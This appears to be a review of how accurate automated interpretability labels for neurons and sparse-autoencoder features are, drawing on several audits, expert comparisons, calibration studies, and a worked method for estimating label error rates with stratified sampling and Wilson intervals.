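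The team tested causal effects on a wider set of labels, covering numbers, verbs, locations, names, times and plurals. These make up 27% of OpenAI's labels, so most of them scored below 0.8. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL performed correctly, such as converting "2 miles" into kilometres. The tests were interchange interventions, which work like the earlier swap between the violin and hammer sentences but replace the values of many neurons at once.

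For each of 256 pairs of prompts per task, the team swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons, choosing them by the scores of their labels, by how well their activations tracked the concept's words in the test prompts, or at random. On most tasks, choosing by label scores worked about as well as choosing at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing by activations worked far better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the causal effect.

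The model therefore had neurons that mattered to these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding them. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so the experiment provides evidence only about groups of labels and can't show that any one label is wrong about its neuron's effects.

Huang and colleagues caution against extending their results to new architectures. Sparse autoencoders should separate some of the unrelated concepts that lowered recall, and explainers have improved since GPT-4. The precision problem is more likely to persist, because random passages rarely contain near misses for any kind of unit. FADE includes a more recent example of a label with a high simulation score and almost no purity. No reliable figure exists for the precision and recall of high-scoring feature labels in general.

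### Audits of Neuronpedia's labels

Neuronpedia's labels sound confident because they are short descriptions with no reservations. Meng, Guo and colleagues wanted to train a model on these labels and first inspected 200 of them by hand (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026). They chose the features at random from an autoencoder with about 262,000 features, trained on layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Finding | Features | Share |
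|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the top-activating examples | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |

Among the features in which the auditors could see a pattern, 49% of the labels were inaccurate (95% interval 35% to 63%). Neuronpedia had also published labels for the other 155 features, in which the auditors could see no pattern.

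The 77.5% may not be typical, because it comes from a single layer and autoencoder, and Meng and colleagues mention neither blinding nor a second rater. Paulo and Belrose tested people on 56 features by showing them passages and asking which one didn't activate the feature. Accuracy averaged 65%, and only one feature in seven scored below 30%, the range they treated as uninterpretable. Their task was also easier, since a person can spot the odd passage out without being able to say what the others share.

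A label can also fit the passages it was based on but fail on others. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested Neuronpedia labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while the words stay the same.

Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept those with labels about meaning. If such a feature tracks the meaning, it should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often these features were inactive on those versions.

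| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| 31 | 9% | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| 40 | 9% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| 53 | 7% | 15% | 26% | 35% |

At layer 53, the 95% intervals were 6% to 9% for the English paraphrases and 31% to 39% for Serbian Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except the Cyrillic one, though its label doesn't mention any limit on language or script.

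The comparison between languages is somewhat biased against Serbian, because Karne selected features that were active in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Karne also recorded activations only on each sentence's last token, so some features counted as misses may have been active earlier in the sentence. The percentages are shares of feature–sentence pairs. In a manual check, most of the labels were accurate on their own top-activating examples.

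Audits that check one feature at a time also miss labels that several features share, such as "plural nouns", because an auditor would mark each one correct. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* describes these shared labels.

### What experts find that scores miss

Researchers usually rely on high scores instead of checking labels by hand. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Three language models wrote labels for each feature, and Llama 3.1 70B helped score each label by fuzzing, detection and embedding. Three interpretability researchers then used the team's software to sort the features into five categories.

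| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels describe the shared pattern | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a topic, domain or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
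| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which activated a second feature. Both labels were accurate, and the expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two.

These shares are not reliable estimates of how common each failure is. The experts put only 88, 85 and 106 features into final categories by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the other 99%. The software also selected which features the experts saw, favouring difficult cases, so even the hand-sorted features aren't a random sample.

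To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. One author decided the correct category for each after consulting Claude Opus 4.8's answer and reasons, but without seeing the experts' answers. The experts were not blinded to the labels or scores. One expert read the labels before the passages and later reversed three decisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring.

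Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. They disagreed mainly on whether a feature was well-explained or noisy, which is the distinction that matters most for an error rate. Each pair had sorted only 16 to 25 of the same features by hand, so the kappas are very uncertain if they come from those features.

The next table shows how often a rule using default thresholds and no human judgement found the right category. For comparison, it also gives the range for the three experts, including the features that their classifiers sorted.

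| Correct category | Scores and thresholds only | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well-explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |

Based on their scores, the rule classed 58% of the noisy features as well-explained, even though the patterns described were absent according to the reference set.

Part of this failure comes from the rule's threshold, which accepts a feature if its labels average above 0.35. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on these tests, so a useless label would usually pass. A threshold above 0.5 might catch more noisy features but would also reject some good labels. The 10% therefore measures how well this rule works, and a better rule could work better with the same scores.

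Kim and colleagues summarise accuracy with macro-F1, the average F1 score across the five categories. Rare categories count as much as common ones, so a few errors among the 11 missed-context features can change the result noticeably. The score-based rule had a macro-F1 of 0.36. The experts scored 0.60 to 0.65 on the features they had sorted by hand, but their classifiers scored only 0.23 to 0.29, which lowered their overall scores to between 0.37 and 0.41. Combining all three experts' answers gave 0.62, mainly because hand-sorted answers replaced those from the classifiers.

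### Stated confidence and "no clear pattern"

No reliable figure exists for how often an explainer's stated confidence in a unit's label matches the label's accuracy. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its answers normally come without a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of adding one, using models fine-tuned to hold a secret word that never appears in their output. They tested four oracles on 6,000 samples for each method. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, the best method is to have the oracle score each one. If the auditor has a set of cases with known answers, adjusting the oracle's probability to match its accuracy on those cases works as well as asking it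 the same question 20 times and measuring how often its answers agree.

A guess at a secret word is either right or wrong, but a unit rarely has one correct label or a short list of candidates. The second method could still work for labels if the researcher first audits some of them and uses those as the known cases.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low when explaining their own answers. For leading commercial models, explanations given with higher confidence were more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but the answers were no more accurate. Smaller open models showed no consistent trend. The models seldom chose "low", so an explainer offered the same three options might rarely use it either.

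A prompt can also let the explainer decline to label a unit. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) prompts the explainer to note when a unit has no clear single explanation and to grade how interpretable it is. The grades would be useful if they matched the results of an independent audit, which would require a separate experiment.

In the Neuronpedia audit, 88.5% of published labels were inaccurate or described no real pattern. If the explainer had output "no clear pattern" for exactly the 155 features without one and kept its other labels, that share would have fallen to 49%. A real explainer would also give this output for some features that do have a pattern, so researchers should report how many features it labelled alongside the error rate.

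Shuffled passages, each from a different feature, can test whether an explainer declines to give a label when it should. Units with a known rule, such as neuron puzzles, would show how often it declines even though a correct label exists.

An explainer's stated probabilities need to be calibrated and to distinguish labels that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. They are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels given a confidence of 80% are correct. An explainer that gives every label 80% is calibrated if 80% of them are correct, but its probabilities don't help anyone choose which labels to check. Suppose another explainer gives 100 labels a confidence of 90% and another 100 a confidence of 60%, and an audit finds 70 and 50 of them correct. This explainer is overconfident, but its probabilities do identify the group with more correct labels.

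### Estimating an error rate for one's own labels

Published error rates can't replace an audit of the labels a researcher plans to use. The researcher should start by writing down what counts as "wrong", before seeing any results, and should include a separate category for units with no coherent pattern.

Top-activating examples test only recall, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes, so the auditors need other examples too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a better task, in which the auditor sees an anonymised label and two texts with similar meanings, and chooses the text that activates the feature. An auditor who guesses is right half the time, so each label needs several pairs. With ten pairs, guessing gets at least eight right about 5% of the time.

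The researcher then divides the labels into score bands and picks labels at random from each, because a simple random sample would contain few high-scoring labels if those are rare. Auditors shouldn't see the scores or know which band a label comes from. In this invented example, the researcher has 100,000 labels and audits 200 from each band.

| Score | All labels | Audited | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
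|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 15–26% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40,000 | 200 | 70 | 35% | 29–42% |
| Below 0.6 | 50,000 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 53–67% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula,

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of audited labels that are wrong, n is the number audited and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 40 wrong labels in 200, p is 0.20 and the formula gives 0.206 ± 0.055, or about 15% to 26%. Ten wrong labels in 50 is also 20%, but the interval is 11% to 33%. With 160 in 800, it narrows to 17% to 23%.

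The audit found 230 wrong labels in 600, or 38%, but that isn't the error rate for the whole collection, because the researcher sampled high-scoring labels more heavily. Each band's rate has to count in proportion to its size:

0.10 × 20% + 0.40 × 35% + 0.50 × 60% = 46%

The 95% interval for this total is about 42% to 50%.

In these calculations, n is the number of labels, even if the auditors answered ten questions about each one. Answers about the same label tend to be right or wrong together, so treating 2,000 answers as independent would make the interval too narrow. To avoid the same problem, Karne computed intervals by resampling whole features with all their sentences.

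The interval covers only the luck of the sample and assumes that the auditors are always right. If they reject a share d of the wrong labels and a share f of the correct ones, the true error rate is

(observed rate − f) / (d − f)

If an audit rejects 90% of wrong labels (d = 0.90) and 5% of correct ones (f = 0.05), an observed error rate of 20% implies a true rate of 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. Adding shuffled labels to the audit gives a rough estimate of d, but the estimate will probably be too high because a label from an unrelated unit is easier to reject than a near miss. Auditing correct labels for units with known rules can provide f.

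A language model can be the auditor if the researcher measures its errors in the same way. Li and colleagues compared their language model judge with one person on 100 pairs of predicted labels. The two agreed on which prediction was better, or that neither was, in 64 pairs, and had opposite preferences in three. In the other 33, only one of them rated one prediction as better. A judge like this may rank methods well and still give a poor estimate of the share of labels that are wrong.

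### Why published error rates can't be averaged

The studies measured different kinds of confidence and counted different things.

| Study | Kind of confidence | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Simulation score of 0.8 or more | Label-fitting words on which the neuron is inactive | 36% |
| Meng and colleagues | Wording | Inaccurate labels, among features with a pattern | 49% |
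| Karne | Wording | Missed English paraphrases | 7–15% |
| Kim and colleagues | Average score above a threshold | Noisy features that the scores accepted as well-explained | 58% |

An average of these numbers would not describe any set of labels. The audit by Meng and colleagues alone supports three error rates. Labels were inaccurate for 11% of all features and for 49% of the features with a pattern. If any label for a feature with no pattern also counts as wrong, the rate is 88.5% of all features.

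How each study chose its cases matters as much. Meng and colleagues picked features at random, Huang and colleagues picked neurons with high scores, and the software in *DECODE* was more likely to pick difficult features. Li and colleagues found that poor reference labels explained 43.5% of the cases they examined, but those cases were all answers that a judge had already scored zero. The *ICA Lens* audit rejected none of 127 labels, but it covered only high-confidence ones, and its auditor had read each label first.

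Converting the results to a common measure requires the original data. For example, to turn the average precision of 0.64 into a share of wrong labels, a researcher would need each label's precision and a cutoff below which a label counts as wrong.
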